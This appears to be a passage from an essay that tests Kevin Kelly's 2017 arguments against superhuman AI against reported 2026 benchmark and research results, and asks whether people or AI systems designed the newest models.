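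TasteVal found a related weakness in Claude Fable 5.1, which rarely repeated an experiment and so could mistake luck for progress. The strongest human experts began by measuring how much a result varied when they repeated an experiment, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Models also did worse when they had no clear measure of success. On four tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method from Claude Opus 5.0, and its multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The experts were shown the scoring method and might also have done worse without it, and four tasks are too few to be sure that the drop was real.

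Explaining is another weak point. When Alpöge tried to produce a readable version of the Riemann proof, he got more than 250,000 pages of what he called an "unreadable travesty of slop", according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*. Good mathematicians can usually explain why a theorem is true as well as prove it. The proof was exceptionally long, so this case may not be typical, but it shows that the ability to find an argument can far exceed the ability to explain it.

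Some low scores are harder to interpret. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of game-like puzzles without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 percent and used fewer actions than people on 96 percent of the levels. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* points out that this relied on OpenAI's own supporting software, and that the model scored only 62.7 percent with the standard software. ASCII explains that OpenAI's software lets the model keep its reasoning from one step to the next. People playing a game also remember what they were thinking a moment ago, so the higher score may be the fairer comparison with them. But closed puzzles like these leave out most of the difficulty of dealing with the real world, as the test's organisers say.

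OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using ordinary computer programs, at roughly 40 minutes a task. Without a human score for the same tasks, we can't tell whether people would have done better. None of these tests covers physical work, such as nursing a patient or repairing a roof. A machine better than any human in nearly all domains would presumably have to do some of that work well, or at least be able to direct other machines that did.

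### Is there anything to be better at?

Kelly argued in 2017 that machines would exceed people in many kinds of thinking, but that "no one entity will do all we do better". One of his two main reasons was that intelligence consists of many different abilities with no common scale. The other was that engineers can't maximise all of these abilities at once, so a mind that does everything will do each thing less well than a specialist. He compared this with physical machines. After two centuries of industry, machines as a group can outdo human muscles at everything, but no single machine can do everything an average person can.

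Recent models support part of this. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee breaks down Epoch AI's overall index of ability by subject. When GPT-6 Astra came out, it had the highest scores overall (166) and in mathematics (170), but in software engineering it scored 164, behind Claude Fable 5.1 with 167. Nobody could have usefully said which of the two was more intelligent without specifying the subject.

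But one mind can be more intelligent than another without a common scale, if it is better at nearly everything. We can say that a healthy adult is more intelligent than a toddler without deciding how many points of arithmetic equal a point of vocabulary. Kelly makes this kind of comparison himself when he says that a frog couldn't invent a mind greater than its own. His comparison would also be meaningless if "smarter than humans" were meaningless because intelligence has many dimensions.

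The argument about trade-offs is also weaker than it looks. Engineers have to trade one ability for another only when their resources are fixed. With more resources, they can increase both, and a data centre can use millions of times as much power as a brain. People are also generalists, so to be more intelligent than a human, a general machine has to outperform the human, not a specialised chess program.

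Kelly also asked why people assume that the limit of intelligence lies far above them. "Why can't we be at the maximum?" he wrote. Results in chess, Go and the mathematics of 2026 show that humans are not at the maximum in those domains, but they don't show where the limit lies in others.

His strongest point may be his criticism of "thinkism", the mistake of supposing that progress needs only more intelligence. Nobody can find out how cells age by thinking alone, because the necessary experiments take years. This would help explain why the most impressive results of 2026 came from mathematics, where a proof requires no experiments. Those results are therefore poor evidence of how quickly machines could pull ahead of people in medicine or any other field where results come slowly.

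### Who made these machines?

Chollet objected in 2017 that only a civilisation, not a single brain, could design a greater intelligence. This still seems right as a description of how people make AI. No single person could have produced Claude or GPT-6 Astra, which depended on thousands of engineers, chip factories and text written by millions of people.

Kelly asks about the human mind "collectively", so for that question this point explains how people might succeed. It would be a serious objection if the question were whether one human brain can design a better one. It does limit what we can infer about the machines. If it took a civilisation to make a mind that is better than a person at mathematics, that mind might also need a civilisation to make a still better one.

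AI systems are now part of that civilisation, and they write most of the code at the leading laboratories. Jaffe and Sherburn cite reports that these systems are automating a large amount of AI research there. If the next model is better than people in nearly all domains, and earlier models did much of the work on it, did humans make it?

Mathematicians have been arguing about a similar question, who deserves credit for work done with AI. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* describes the Leiden Declaration of June 2026, which thousands of them have signed. Under the declaration, credit and responsibility belong to people, however much an AI system contributed. AI companies differ in how they credit such work. OpenAI has published results under the company's name alone, Anthropic has listed Claude as an author, and Google DeepMind names its researchers. David Holmes, who helped to write the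 declaration, says authorship used to combine several roles: having the idea, writing the text, answering questions about the work and taking responsibility for it.

The role of designer can likewise be divided. Different parties may decide what kind of mind to build, invent the training method, write the code, and judge whether the result is good enough. At present people decide what to build and make the final judgment on the result, while AI systems do most of the coding and a growing share of the experiments. Whether people are the designers depends on which of these tasks we care about.

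Kelly asks whether people lack a capacity they would need, and the answer doesn't depend on how credit is divided between people and AI systems. If people lack the capacity and an AI system supplies it, then they have already produced a mind that has it, by training that system, and they can use that mind to make the next one. It would be different if aliens had given people the first model, as the chimpanzee was given AlphaGo Zero's training program, but people made the model themselves.

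If people needed AI systems to get past some point, then Kelly was right that the unaided human mind was insufficient there. But it is also insufficient for designing a modern computer chip, which engineers can lay out only with the help of earlier computers, and we still say that people can make chips.

The case would be harder if one model chose the goal for its successor, designed the training and judged the result, while people only paid for the electricity. People would then have made the first model but not designed its successor. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion only requires people to make the first machine that can do this. None of the 2026 results is such a case, because people chose at least the problem or the measure of success in all of them.

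### Is every possible mind now within reach?

Kelly's optimistic hypothesis is that all possible minds are within reach. Superhuman chess programs don't support it, and neither would a machine that was better than people at everything, because one success shows only that one step is possible.

Taken literally, the claim that humans can reach every possible mind is either trivial or false. If minds are programs, anyone with unlimited time can reach them all by listing every possible program. With limited time, some minds are almost certainly out of reach. For example, if someone multiplies two secret 500-digit primes and publishes the result, one possible mind has those primes in its memory. Anybody could recognise that mind by checking its answer with a single multiplication. But finding the primes with known methods on ordinary computers would take far longer than the age of the universe,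 and nobody could use a score to tell whether a machine was getting closer.

A more reasonable version of Kelly's claim is that each better mind can make another that is better by a worthwhile amount, for a long time to come. Alexander's theorem about declining chains of makers doesn't rule this out, because nobody has the proof of truthfulness that it requires. But there is little evidence for the claim. In TasteVal, the multiplier for the best models doubled about every three months after December 2025. But when Jaffe and Sherburn judged only the quality of the final results, regardless of how many hours of experiments went into them, they found a doubling about every 15 months since 2023, with no acceleration.

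Both figures show steady improvement, as we would expect if better models were helping to make better models. But people were also spending much more on chips and data over the same period, which could produce the same trend even if the models had not helped.
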